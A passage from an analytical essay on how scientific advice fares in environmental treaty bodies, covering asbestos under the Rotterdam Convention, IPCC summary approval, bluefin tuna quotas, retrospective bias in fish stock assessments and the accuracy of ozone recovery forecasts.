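Governments have much less freedom to proceed under the Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. Listing a chemical requires exporting countries to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept shipments, but does not ban the chemical. In 2005, the treaty's review committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos. All forms of asbestos cause cancer, but countries that mine or use chrysotile argued that workers could handle it safely.

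The Rotterdam conference can add a chemical only by consensus, and it did not list chrysotile at any regular meeting from 2006 to 2025. Canada, which once exported it, dropped its opposition in 2012. Russia and Kazakhstan, both large producers, continued to object. In 2023 several governments proposed a new list that the conference could expand by a three-quarters vote, but the conference did not adopt it.

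The endosulfan and chrysotile cases suggest that the voting rule mattered. Under both treaties, a committee of experts recommended action against the wishes of a producing country, but only the Stockholm conference could act on the recommendation without that country's agreement. The comparison is imperfect because the cases differ in many other ways. For example, farmers had alternatives to endosulfan, and the asbestos producers may have fought harder because they had more to lose.

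### The country groups in the 2014 climate summary

Governments have more direct control over the wording of IPCC summaries. Scientists write the chapters, which go through two rounds of review. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers one sentence at a time. The authors can refuse a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but a delegation that dislikes an accurate sentence can hold up approval until the meeting changes or removes it.

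In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on ways to reduce emissions. Graphs in the draft sorted countries into four income groups and showed that emissions had grown rapidly in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China and Brazil. Several governments objected, and the meeting removed the graphs from the summary, though they remained in the longer report.

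The timing explains much of the resistance. Governments were negotiating the agreement they would adopt in Paris the following year, and arguing about whether to keep the old division between developed and developing countries. Graphs by income group suggested a different division, in which fast-growing economies might have to do more. Critics could reasonably say that the grouping was a choice. Emissions per person, or each country's total since 1850, would have drawn attention to rich countries' responsibility.

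Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut most of the useful material from his part of the summary as well. He saw a conflict of interest in asking climate negotiators to approve text about climate negotiations. He continued to defend the underlying chapters.

Andresen and colleagues set out the case for government approval. They report that most analysts think it makes the IPCC more legitimate and more relevant to policy. Many people in poorer countries see "autonomous" science as the work of rich countries for their own benefit, so their governments want a say before the text is final. A government that has approved a sentence also finds it awkward to dispute that sentence in later negotiations. In 2014, gaining this support meant losing accurate and useful information from the pages that politicians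 were most likely to read. The full report kept the graphs, so researchers could compare the two versions and see what had been lost.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna

These disputes were all about what a scientific body or a conference could agree to put in writing. In the case of Atlantic bluefin tuna, the scientists agreed on and published a clear warning, but governments set much higher catch limits anyway.

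The larger of the two Atlantic bluefin stocks lives in the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean. In the 1990s, companies began using large nets to catch tuna in the Mediterranean and fattening them in cages for the Japanese market. The trade was very profitable, and the fleet grew well beyond what the stock could support. By 2006 the scientific committee of ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, believed that boats were taking about 50,000 tonnes a year, although the limit was 32,000.

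The committee warned that the stock could collapse. To start a recovery, it advised governments to close the Mediterranean during spawning and protect small fish, which it expected to cut catches to about 15,000 tonnes or less. The commission adopted a 15-year recovery plan that November. The plan raised the minimum size and closed the fishery for part of the year, but set the 2007 limit at 29,500 tonnes, nearly twice the recommended catch. This gave countries with large fleets time to adjust, but the stock continued to shrink.

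| Decision | Scientists' advice (tonnes a year) | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, for 2007 | About 15,000 or less | 29,500 |
| 2008, for 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 22,000 |
| 2009, for 2010 | 8,500 to 15,000, from the 2008 assessment | 13,500 |
| 2010, for 2011 | 13,500 or less | 12,900 |

Even the 2007 limit did little to restrain fishing. The scientists estimated indirectly, from the number of boats and how much each could catch, that fleets had taken about 61,000 tonnes that year, twice the limit and four times the advised catch.

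In 2008 ICCAT asked three outside experts, from Australia, Japan and Canada, to review its performance. They thought the commission had broadly sound rules and had received good scientific advice. They blamed member governments for ignoring the advice and not controlling their own boats. They called the management of the eastern stock "an international disgrace" and recommended suspending the fishery until governments complied with the rules. That November the commission instead cut the catch limit to 22,000 tonnes, still well above the scientific advice.

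In 2009, Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in Atlantic bluefin under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. A ban would have closed the Japanese market to Mediterranean fleets. In November, with the vote a few months away, ICCAT cut the limit for 2010 to 13,500 tonnes, finally within the range its scientists had advised. Japan and other fishing countries defeated the ban in March 2010. The commission nevertheless kept limits close to 13,000 tonnes through 2014, while governments scrapped or withdrew boats, placed observers on the net fleet and tightened the catch document system.

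The stock recovered faster than most people expected, helped by large numbers of fish born in the mid-2000s. The commission raised the catch limit in steps to 36,000 tonnes by 2020. Under the management procedure it adopted in 2022, the limit rose to 40,570 tonnes a year for 2023 to 2025 and then to about 48,400 for 2026 to 2028. Fleets can now legally catch more than three times what the scientists advised in 2006, but a recovered stock can support a larger catch than a depleted one, so the increase does not mean that the old advice was too strict.

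### How much the design explains

Andresen and colleagues offer a general explanation for these differences. In the six environmental regimes they reviewed, the nature of the problem mattered more than how governments organised scientific advice, which made some difference but seldom decided the outcome. They call a problem "malign" when strong interests or values divide governments, and "benign" when governments mostly want the same thing and can afford to act. Scientific agreement helps with benign problems, but governments can accept the science on a malign one and still do too little, as they have with climate change.

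They therefore advise designing advisory bodies so that scientists have autonomy while producing their findings, and governments have some involvement later, when scientists turn the findings into something negotiators can use. The more politically contested the subject, the more involvement governments will demand. The ozone panels could keep a lot of autonomy because their subject was less contested, while the IPCC gave governments control over the final stage.

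The bluefin tuna case best supports the main argument. ICCAT had the same scientific committee in 2006 and 2009, and its advice hardly changed. The commission cut the catch limit below 15,000 tonnes only when the fishing countries faced the loss of their export market. Changing how the scientists' report was approved would have made no difference, because the commission already had a clear report. The South Georgia case also supports the argument, since countries had agreed catch limits there by consensus for decades before Russia decided to withhold its agreement.

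The chemicals cases fit Andresen and colleagues' account less well, because the power to vote seems to have made a real difference in them. Andresen and colleagues were writing mainly about the design of scientific committees, and these voting rules belong to the conferences that receive the advice, so the cases don't directly contradict the account. But they do suggest that an account of how science influences decisions should give more weight to the rules for making those decisions.

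The idea that governments should have little influence early on and more later fits the IPCC well but Antarctic fishing less well. Governments there take part at every stage through their national scientists, but this did not make Russia or China accept the results. Involvement can help a government trust a finding it was inclined to doubt, but is much less likely to win over a government that understands the finding and expects to lose money or bargaining power by accepting it.

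The six regimes are also a small sample, and it is hard to separate the effect of a committee's design from the effect of the problem it studies. Andresen and colleagues classify ozone depletion as a benign problem partly because the panels reached a scientific consensus. If the panels' design helped produce that consensus, some of the success attributed to a benign problem was due to the design.

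The cases suggest that decision rules matter most when only a few governments object. In 2021 all but one member of the Antarctic scientific committee considered the proposed toothfish catch precautionary, so almost any voting rule would have produced a recommendation. A vote would have been much less likely to protect bluefin tuna in 2006, when the governments with the largest fleets wanted the higher catch limit and could not control the boats they already had.

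## Checking fishery assessments against later knowledge

When the commissions argued over bluefin tuna and toothfish, they could not know whether their scientists' figures were right. Years later, scientists can check many such figures against a hindcast, which is a newer model's estimate for the same year. If a 2010 assessment put that year's breeding stock at 130,000 tonnes and a 2020 assessment puts the 2010 stock at 100,000, the original estimate was apparently 30 per cent too high.

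A single gap like this may be bad luck. But a committee whose estimates turn out too high year after year has a retrospective bias, and it could have anticipated the next error.

### Mohn's rho

Fishery scientists usually measure this bias with Mohn's rho, named after the Canadian scientist Robert Mohn. It is the average gap between the old estimates and the latest ones, as a proportion of the latest:

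ρ = average of (old estimate − latest estimate) ÷ latest estimate

Suppose three yearly assessments put a stock at 120,000, 115,000 and 130,000 tonnes, and the latest model gives 100,000 tonnes for each of those years. As fractions of the latest figures, the gaps are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30, so rho is 0.65 ÷ 3, or 0.217. The estimates were about 22 per cent too high on average. A negative rho would mean they were too low on average.

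If the commission had wanted fleets to take 20 per cent of the stock in the third year, it would have set a limit of 26,000 tonnes, which was 26 per cent of the actual stock. Scientists who expect the bias to continue can divide their next estimate by 1.217 before they calculate a limit, which would reduce another estimate of 130,000 tonnes to about 107,000.

Scientists can calculate rho without waiting years. They run today's model without the latest year of data, then without the latest two years, and so on, and measure how much each result differs from that of the full run. Under a common rule of thumb, a rho above about 0.2 is a warning sign in long-lived fish. This is only a rough guide because rho often averages just five or so of these differences, and chance errors in a few years can make it large. An ICES working group has developed a method for estimating the uncertainty in rho.

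The calculation can show that an assessment has a problem before anyone knows the cause. *Independent External Review of Patagonian toothfish, Dissostichus eleginoides* (Licandeo and Ianelli, 2025) reported notable retrospective patterns in Chile's assessment of that species and warned that the assessment might be overestimating the current stock.

An assessment can have a rho of zero and still be inaccurate. Rho is an average, so one estimate that is 30 per cent too high and another that is 30 per cent too low cancel out. The shortened runs also all use the same model, so they share any mistake in its assumptions.

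### Old and new estimates for 230 stocks

The largest comparison of this kind appeared in *Science* in August 2024. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues collected 986 assessments of 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. They checked 756 older assessments against the latest one for the same stock. For each older assessment, they compared the estimate for its final year, which managers would have used to set catches, with the latest assessment's hindcast for that year.

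The comparison mostly used depletion, meaning the breeding stock as a share of its historical maximum, because few assessments gave a figure for the unfished stock. In the 38 stocks that had both figures, the two were very similar. A stock counted as overfished below 40 per cent of its maximum and as collapsed below 10 per cent.

The older assessments had overestimated 152 of the stocks (66 per cent) and underestimated 77. Across all stocks, the average overestimate was 11.5 per cent. In 17 per cent of the older assessments, the estimate was more than 1.5 times the later value, and in 8.5 per cent it was more than twice that value. Half of the estimates fell between 10 per cent below the later value and 32 per cent above it.

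Estimates for the same year also changed by a factor of 1.40 on average between one assessment and the next. Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska was fairly typical, with a factor of 1.49. Edgar and colleagues note that such changes greatly exceeded the uncertainty ranges of individual models. Those ranges mostly reflect random error within one model and leave out the possibility that scientists chose the wrong model or the wrong natural death rate, so a commission that relied on the ranges would have been overconfident.

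Estimates for depleted and healthy stocks changed in opposite directions, which the average does not show. With 14 years of hindsight, the estimates for collapsed stocks had halved, while those for healthy stocks had risen by 23 per cent. The original assessments had placed both kinds closer to average than the later ones did. Fleets lose some catch when assessments underestimate a healthy stock, but overestimating a depleted stock can lead a commission to allow fishing that stops it from recovering.

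Overfished stocks also showed what Edgar and colleagues call "phantom recoveries". The overestimate was largest in the final year of an assessment and much smaller in earlier years. If a stock has stayed at 20,000 tonnes for five years, and its assessment gets the first four years right but puts the last at 28,000, the graph will show a stock that has begun to recover. The next assessment will correct that year to 20,000 and may show a new upturn at the end. Managers could see signs of recovery for a decade while the stock stayed the same size. Amanda Bates, who co-wrote the study, warns in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) that a real decline might go unnoticed until it was too late for precautions.

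The bias tended to be greater in fast-warming seas and smaller for stocks with long data series. Recent assessments were no less biased than earlier ones, so older methods were not the only cause.

The researchers also estimated how today's figures would look after another ten years of data if each stock's bias continued. The estimated number of collapsed stocks rose from 13 to 24, and the number below 20 per cent of their maximum rose from 41 to 53.

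### Weaknesses in the comparison

The latest assessment is also an estimate, and it may share the bias of the earlier assessments it is used to check. Its hindcasts for the years just before it was made still rest on incomplete data, so they may also be too high, in which case the study understates the error.

Another problem could exaggerate the difference between depleted and healthy stocks. For example, 100 stocks might all be at 40 per cent of their historical maximum, with each assessment 10 percentage points too high or too low at random, so there is no bias. The stocks would fall into four equal groups.

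| Number of stocks | Older assessment | Latest assessment | Class according to the latest assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30% | 30% | Overfished |
| 25 | 50% | 30% | Overfished |
| 25 | 30% | 50% | Healthy |
| 25 | 50% | 50% | Healthy |

In the "overfished" half, the older assessments average 40 per cent and the latest ones 30 per cent, so the older ones seem to have been a third too high. In the "healthy" half, the older assessments seem to have been a fifth too low. Sorting the stocks by their latest estimates created both differences, because the half that looks overfished contains all the stocks whose latest estimate is too low.

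Edgar and colleagues also sorted the stocks by their condition five years before the final assessment year, and the results changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that underestimates a stock in one year often underestimates it in nearby years too. Sorting stocks by the average of the old and new estimates, or by surveys that neither model used, would be a better test. The overall overestimate of 11.5 per cent does not depend on sorting, so it is more reliable than the contrast between healthy and depleted stocks.

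The figure of 24 collapsed stocks is also less secure. The latest assessments put 13 stocks below 10 per cent of their maximum, the threshold for collapse, and 28 between 10 and 20 per cent. Because more stocks are just above the threshold than below it, random errors in the corrections would tend to move more stocks down across it than up, and some of the extra collapses may be due to those errors.

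The collection also mixes assessments by treaty bodies with national ones, such as the American assessments of Alaskan cod. The study gives no separate results for treaty bodies or tuna, so its percentages are not an error rate for either. Because these stocks have better records and management than most, the percentages are also weak evidence about fisheries with hardly any data.

European eel assessments are a rare case that can be checked against field monitoring instead of a later model. European Union countries must let a certain weight of adult eels escape to sea to breed, and scientists can monitor the migrating eels in some rivers. *Risks of regionalized stock assessments for widely distributed species* compared local assessments with this monitoring and found that models simulating the eels' life cycle frequently overestimated how many escaped. Eels in rivers are a special case,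 but these overestimates cannot be an artifact of comparing one model with another.

### Why estimates run high

In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published with the study, Froese and Pauly (2024) mainly blame assumptions that overstate how fast depleted stocks grow. Most models assume that when fish are scarce, each adult leaves more surviving young because there is less competition for food and space. If scientists overestimate this effect, their model will add young fish that never existed. The error will be largest in depleted stocks, and the model will keep predicting a recovery.

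Froese and Pauly also think that standard models are too complicated. Some have more than 40 parameters and settings, and scientists have to assume values for several of them, so modellers can unintentionally arrive at the result they expected. Froese and others used records from nearly 100 stocks to compare a widely used complex model with a simple two-parameter model. The simple model matched the observed catches and stock sizes better, especially for depleted stocks. But a two-parameter model will also fail if warmer water changes how fast a stock can grow, and it has fewer ways to represent the change.

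In *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts*, Keith, Bowlby and colleagues (2026) studied 77 fish stocks and found that most tended to grow faster when they became smaller. But the ability to recover from low numbers differed greatly between stocks of the same species, notably Atlantic cod. Scientists who borrow a recovery rate from a healthier cod stock elsewhere could be badly wrong. The study's data come from stock assessments, so any bias in those assessments could also affect its results.

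Reviewing only the low assessments can also introduce a bias unintentionally. Suppose a fisheries agency has ten stocks that could each support a catch of 100 tonnes. Five are assessed at 80 tonnes and five at 120, for an average of 100. The five low figures alarm the industry, so the agency orders new assessments of those stocks. Each new assessment is as likely to come out at 120 as at 80, so the expected average for those five is 100. Nobody questions the five high figures, so the expected average for all ten stocks rises to 110.

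In *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, Satterthwaite (2023) simulated two million stocks and found that unbiased assessments led to inflated catch limits when reviewers looked harder at the pessimistic ones. Satterthwaite, who works for the US fisheries service, thinks a plausible amount of uneven scrutiny would be unlikely to ruin scientific advice, but it could still cancel part of the safety margin. Under a common American rule, a council cuts the estimated limit by about 6 per cent if it accepts a 45 per cent chance of overfishing, and by about 12 per cent if it accepts a 40 per cent chance. Satterthwaite found that the bias could be about as large as the difference between such margins.

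The example comes from national fisheries, but treaty commissions have a similar incentive. A government facing a large cut in its catch will ask its scientists to look for errors, and is much less likely to do so when the results are good. Rechecking a poor result can find a real mistake, but failing to check good results as carefully creates a bias.

### Proposed remedies and the defence of ICES

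Edgar and colleagues list ten conditions for better assessments. They want managers to leave a larger safety margin, and scientists to compare several models, with a separate "red team" that looks for pessimistic explanations. Scientists should guard against their own expectations, choose parameters independently and describe every source of uncertainty. They should also check overfished stocks for retrospective bias, allow for warming seas, and publish their data and code. The last two call for evidence from outside the fishery, through surveys that do not depend on fishing boats and surveys in reserves where nobody fishes.

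Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, replied in a news report reposted by Saving Seafood (2024) that fisheries managers already do many of these things. The southern bluefin tuna commission, for example, tests its catch rule on many models and uses genetic data as well as catch rates. But the use of these practices in some fisheries does not show that the practices have removed the bias. Edgar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the conditions already apply in particular regions, but they want all of them to apply everywhere.

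Froese and Pauly suggest setting catches from the lower end of the uncertainty range when a model is in serious doubt. This would help depleted stocks, but it would also reduce catches from healthy stocks, which assessments already tend to underestimate. The lower end may also still be too high if the range reflects only one model's random error. Dividing an estimate by one plus rho corrects for the known bias, as long as the bias continues in the same direction.

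Without such a correction, an assessment can show a recovery that did not happen. According to GEOMAR, the German ocean research centre where Froese works, the ICES assessments of 2018 and 2021 showed phantom recoveries of North Sea sole. Froese and Pauly ask why scientists who knew about a strong bias did not lower their estimates or at least widen the range.

The argument became more heated in May 2025, when Froese and others published an article in *Science* on the "systemic failure" of European fisheries management. They wanted quotas set independently of national interests (GEOMAR, *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink*, 2025). Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf defended ICES in *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* (2025). They work for the Thünen Institute, a German government research organisation that takes part in ICES assessments.

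The defenders report that scientists checked 2025 predictions of breeding stock for 63 ICES stocks, and that these differed from the following year's estimates by an average of 3 per cent. This is a different measure from the 11.5 per cent figure, because scientists add only a little new data in one year, while the errors in depleted stocks that Edgar and colleagues found grew over many years. The defenders also do not say whether high and low errors cancelled out. If they did, one stock overestimated by 43 per cent and another underestimated by 37 per cent would also give an average of 3 per cent.

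Zimmermann and colleagues accept that ICES's models for the Baltic tend to be too optimistic. The models are based on past data, but pollution, warming and a lack of oxygen are changing that sea quickly. They say ICES has corrected for systematic errors since 2020. From 2020 to 2023, ministers also allowed for the uncertainty by setting lower quotas for western Baltic cod than the scientists recommended.

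They also point out that the share of fish stocks being fished too heavily in the EU's North Atlantic waters fell from nearly 75 per cent in 2004 to almost 20 per cent in 2023. This is probably a real improvement, but the estimates of fishing pressure come from the same assessments. When scientists overestimate the size of a stock, they underestimate the share of it that fleets are catching, so the latest figures may be too low.

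ICES has revised its stock estimates both up and down. Before 2023, yearly updates to its Northern Shelf cod assessment tended to lower the estimated stock. The *Benchmark workshop on mackerel and Norwegian spring-spawning herring (WKBMACNSSH)* raised the estimated breeding stock of mackerel by 60 per cent.

### Northern cod before the closure

Misleading catch rates were one of the main reasons Canadian scientists overestimated the northern cod stock in the 1980s. Foreign trawlers had depleted the stock in the 1960s, when the yearly catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles and took control of nearly all the fishing grounds. It aimed for fleets to take about a sixth of the fishable cod each year, based on a death rate of about 0.2 from fishing and 0.2 from natural causes.

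The scientists had a research survey, but it had not been running for long and its results varied widely from year to year. They also used the catch rates of Canada's offshore trawlers. These rates rose quickly after 1977, partly because the stock grew for a few years and partly because crews were getting better at finding and catching the cod.

Cod made the problem worse by gathering in dense schools. Suppose a stock shrinks from ten schools to five, each as dense as before. A skipper with good sonar can still find a school and fill the net just as quickly, so the catch rate hardly changes. Scientists call this "hyperstability". A research ship that tows its net at randomly chosen places will hit a school half as often, so its catch will show the decline.

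Inshore fishers, who relied on cod coming to the coast in summer, complained in the 1980s that fewer were arriving. In 1986 their association paid for an independent review, which argued that the official assessments were too optimistic. But cold water could also have explained the smaller numbers, because it can keep cod away from the shore. An unusually high survey result that year also made the stock look healthy.

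By early 1989 the government's scientists had concluded that they had greatly underestimated the fishing pressure. Later estimates put the death rate from fishing at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for much of the decade, so fleets were taking about a third of the fishable cod each year, twice the intended share. Meeting the original target would have required cutting the catch limit from 266,000 tonnes in 1988 to about 125,000. The government set it at 235,000 because it feared job losses. The scientists were responsible for the earlier errors, but ministers allowed overfishing to continue after the scientists had corrected them. Researchers still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed to the final collapse.

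The treaty body, the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), had a smaller role. Founded in 1979, it regulates fishing beyond Canada's 200-mile limit, where a small part of the stock lives. Its scientists also examined northern cod, but Canada supplied most of the data and did most of the assessment work. The European Community rejected NAFO's restrictions and set its own quotas, and European boats added to the fishing pressure outside the limit. The overestimates are therefore mainly evidence against a national system, but they are still relevant to treaties because many tuna committees also depend on commercial catch rates.

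Canada has since changed its view of how depleted northern cod still is. In 2021 its scientists put the stock at about half the limit reference point, the level below which they consider a stock seriously harmed. They had based that limit on the stock in the 1980s. In 2023, using a model with data back to 1954, they lowered the limit to 315,000 tonnes and concluded that the stock had been above it since about 2016. Canada ended its moratorium in 2024 and set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes.

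The longer record was a good reason to reconsider the limit, but changing the limit did not change the size of the stock. Anyone who compares the stock's old and new status could mistake the revision for a sudden recovery. Readers can avoid this mistake by comparing estimates in tonnes for the same year, or by measuring each stock against its own historical maximum, as Edgar and colleagues did.

### Eastern Baltic cod

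Around 2010, ICES's assessments showed cod in the eastern Baltic recovering strongly. A few years later, fishers were struggling to catch their quotas and the cod were small and thin. In 2014 ICES stopped using its usual model for the stock, partly because scientists could no longer read the fish's ages reliably. When ICES returned to a full assessment in 2019, it found that the breeding stock was below the level needed for healthy reproduction and would probably stay there for years even without fishing. Targeted fishing has been illegal since then.

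*New insights into the recent collapse of Eastern Baltic cod* (Eero, Brander and colleagues, 2023) traces the cod's health back to the 1940s using old records from research institutes around the Baltic. The fish now mature at a smaller size and live in a smaller area than at any time in those 80 years. More are dying of natural causes, and the stock produces no surplus for fleets to catch. Possible causes include a lack of oxygen, poor food, a vitamin deficiency and parasites spread by the growing seal population, but scientists do not agree on how important each one is.

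A rise in natural deaths can make a forecast far too high even when scientists start with an accurate count. Suppose there are a million cod, and the death rate from fishing is 0.2. If scientists assume a natural death rate of 0.2, they will forecast that about 670,000 fish will survive the year. If the natural rate has risen to 0.6, only about 449,000 will survive, and the forecast will be 49 per cent too high. The next survey will show fewer fish than expected, but scientists may take a few years to tell a real change from a poor survey. If age readings are unreliable too, they cannot easily follow a cohort to see when its fish disappeared.

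In *The multiannual plan for the Baltic Sea*, a study for the European Parliament, Möllmann (2025) concludes that ICES often overestimated the size of depleted Baltic stocks and so recommended catches that were too high. According to the study, this drove western Baltic cod and central Baltic herring to further collapse, and "likely" did the same to eastern Baltic cod. The "likely" is sensible because changes in the sea could have harmed eastern Baltic cod even if the advice had been perfect.

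Ministers share the blame. Möllmann found that they often set quotas above the scientific advice and ignored advice to stop catching eastern Baltic cod altogether. Fleets often could not catch all the fish these high quotas allowed, which suggested that there were fewer fish than the assessments had estimated. Quotas can go unused for other reasons, such as low prices, but a large unused quota is a good reason to recheck an assessment.

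The historical records also affect what counts as a recovery. Systematic international monitoring began in the early 1990s, so scientists came to treat the cod of that time as normal. Eero and colleagues found that the cod's good condition from the 1970s to the early 1990s was exceptional, and that cod had been about as thin in the 1940s and 1950s as they are now. A recovery target based on the exceptional years may be out of reach. But the older records do not make the stock's current state normal, because its combination of poor health, small size and a shrunken range was not common in the past.

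### Bigeye tuna in the western Pacific

Scientists seem to have been far too pessimistic about bigeye tuna in the western and central Pacific. The Pacific Community, which assesses the stock, estimated in 2014 that breeding biomass was about 16 per cent of its unfished level, below the commission's limit of 20 per cent, and that fishing pressure was too high. The 2017 assessment gave a middle estimate of about 32 per cent and put the chance that the stock was below the limit at roughly one in six.

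The estimate changed because scientists had revised the model, not because the bigeye population had doubled in three years. They had divided the ocean into different regions and, more importantly, changed their assumptions about how the fish grew. A study of growth rings in bigeye ear bones showed that older fish were smaller than the previous model assumed.

This matters because tuna scientists estimate fishing pressure partly from the sizes of the fish that boats catch. Suppose boats catch very few bigeye longer than 160 centimetres. If scientists think bigeye normally grow well beyond that length, they will conclude that boats are killing most of them before they grow that long. But if most bigeye stop growing at around 160 centimetres, the same catches are consistent with much lighter fishing and a larger stock.

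When scientists ran the 2017 models with the old growth curve, the results were again much worse, which confirms how much they depended on this assumption. Calculating Mohn's rho for the 2014 assessment would not have exposed the problem, because every shortened run would have used the same growth curve. The runs could have produced similar stock estimates that were all far too low.

The commission relaxed some of its fishing restrictions at the end of 2017. Waiting for more evidence would have been safer, because the scientists had examined few ear bones from the largest fish. In 2018 they added more of these to the growth study and dropped the old growth curve. The middle estimate rose to about 36 per cent, and the stock was not below the limit in any of the remaining models.

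A commission is more likely to pay for further research after a bad result than after a good one, which is the uneven scrutiny that Satterthwaite describes. In this case, though, the scientists had measured something new about the fish rather than trying different models until the result improved. Assessments in 2020 and 2023 also put bigeye well above the limit, but they are only partly independent confirmation because they relied on much of the same growth data.

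## Checking ozone and climate assessments against later knowledge

Unlike most fishery scientists, ozone and climate scientists can check a panel's predictions against direct measurements from balloons, satellites and tide gauges. These measurements show that, as in fisheries, forecasts of ozone recovery and sea level have more often been too optimistic than too pessimistic, but temperature forecasts have been both too high and too low.

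### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol's three panels each publish a full assessment every four years. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers harm to health, crops and wildlife, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers substitutes and their cost.

According to the timetable published by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), outside experts reviewed the second draft of the 2026 science assessment in late April, and authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June. The panel met in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary. The summary is now out, ahead of the full report, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

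### Forecasts of Antarctic recovery

The science panel's best-known forecast is the year when ozone over Antarctica will return to its 1980 level, before the ozone hole became severe.

| Assessment | Expected return to the 1980 level | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | About 2045 | Expected fall in chlorine and bromine, for the ozone layer as a whole |
| 1998 | About 2050 | The same method with newer figures |
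| 2002 | Around the middle of the century | Early models of Antarctic ozone |
| 2006 | 2060 to 2075 | A better estimate of how slowly chlorine leaves the polar air |
| 2010 and 2014 | 2045 to 2060 | A new group of models that combined chemistry and climate |
| 2018 | The 2060s | Newer models and longer estimated lifetimes for some chemicals |
| 2022 | About 2066, with a range of 2049 to 2077 | Newer models again |

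In 1994 the panel expected ozone to recover in 2045. By 2022, despite the progress made since then, it had pushed that estimate back 21 years, to 2066.

The largest change came in 2006. Earlier estimates had treated the air over Antarctica as if, like air at middle latitudes, it had spent about three years in the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone. Antarctic air has been there for more than five years, so it responds later when emissions fall, and sunlight has had longer to break up the CFCs in it and release their chlorine.

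The estimated lifetime of each chemical also matters. In 2013 scientists raised their estimate for CFC-11 from 45 years to 52. The share of a gas left after t years is e^(−t/lifetime), so a gas with a lifetime of 45 years takes about 49 years to fall to a third of its starting amount. With a lifetime of 52 years it takes about 57 years, which is eight years longer.

A rough calculation shows why the date is so hard to predict. Stephen Montzka, the NOAA scientist who detected the CFC-11 violations, says ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025). If they fell exactly a third of the way in 25 years and continued at that pace, they would reach that level in 2075. If they fell 38 per cent of the way, they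 would reach it in 2066. The real decline does not follow a straight line, but a small error in the rate can still move the date by a decade.

The recovery date in the 2022 assessment is also based on the assumption that current policies stay in place, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which sponsors the assessment with the UN Environment Programme. The assessment projected recovery by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 in the rest of the world.

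In November 2025, NASA and NOAA estimated that the Antarctic ozone hole would recover around the late 2060s. Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, reported that the hole could recover by the 2070s. The difference may be only rounding.

### What the instruments found

Scientists made their worst mistake about ozone before the panels existed. In the early 1980s, they expected CFCs to destroy a few per cent of the world's ozone over many decades. In 1985, researchers from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. Models had not predicted this because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles, which form in the extreme cold over Antarctica.

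The panels did much better once they understood those reactions. In 1994 the science panel expected chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to peak within about five years. They peaked over Antarctica around 2000, slightly later than expected, and have fallen since. This is a good test because scientists measure the gases directly, and governments could influence the readings only by cutting production.

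Testing the forecast for ozone itself takes longer because the weather changes the hole so much from year to year. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. The "hole" is the area with fewer than 220 units. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, with an average area of 18.7 million square kilometres. The amount of missing ozone peaked that season at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026).

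The hole then grew by about a third in a single year. NOAA (2026) reports that it averaged 25 million square kilometres in 2026, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong ring of winds had kept the Antarctic air cold. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. It was also shallower than in the worst years, with ozone at the South Pole falling to 105 Dobson units, compared with a record low of 92 in 2006, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026).

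Single years are an unreliable test of the panel's findings, because recovery looked ahead of schedule in 2025 and seemed to have failed in 2026. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) used a more reliable test. Falling chlorine should raise ozone more at some heights and in some months than in others, and this pattern differs from the one that weather produces. The paper compared the expected pattern with satellite records and found that it was detectable with 95 per cent confidence by 2018. The result confirms that the treaty is working, but it does not show whether recovery will come in 2055 or 2075.

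The panel's weakest assumptions have been about future emissions. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 assessment found that factories were releasing more of several groups of chemicals than expected, including some CFCs used to make other products. The illegal CFC-11 production in China was also unexpected.

### Forecasts of substitutes and their cost

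The technology panel has a harder job in one way, because its forecasts, unlike forecasts about the atmosphere, can change the outcome. If it tells governments that industry can do without a chemical by a certain date, they may ban the chemical from that date, and companies will then hurry to find a substitute.

In 1989 the panel's predecessor judged that industry could cut the main CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. Rich countries ended nearly all their CFC production by the start of 1996. The forecast was too cautious, probably in part because it encouraged governments to set earlier deadlines. Many of the panel's experts came from companies that made or used the chemicals, so they knew which substitutes worked. Their employers had an interest in delaying the phase-out, but the panel's advice did not prevent it from happening quickly.

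The cost of phasing out CFCs also seems to have been lower than expected. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use would cost about $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 it estimated that eliminating CFCs would cost $2.45 per kilogram. Both figures were forecasts by a national agency, so they are only indirect evidence about the panel. The final cost is also hard to determine, because companies redesigned equipment for many reasons at once.

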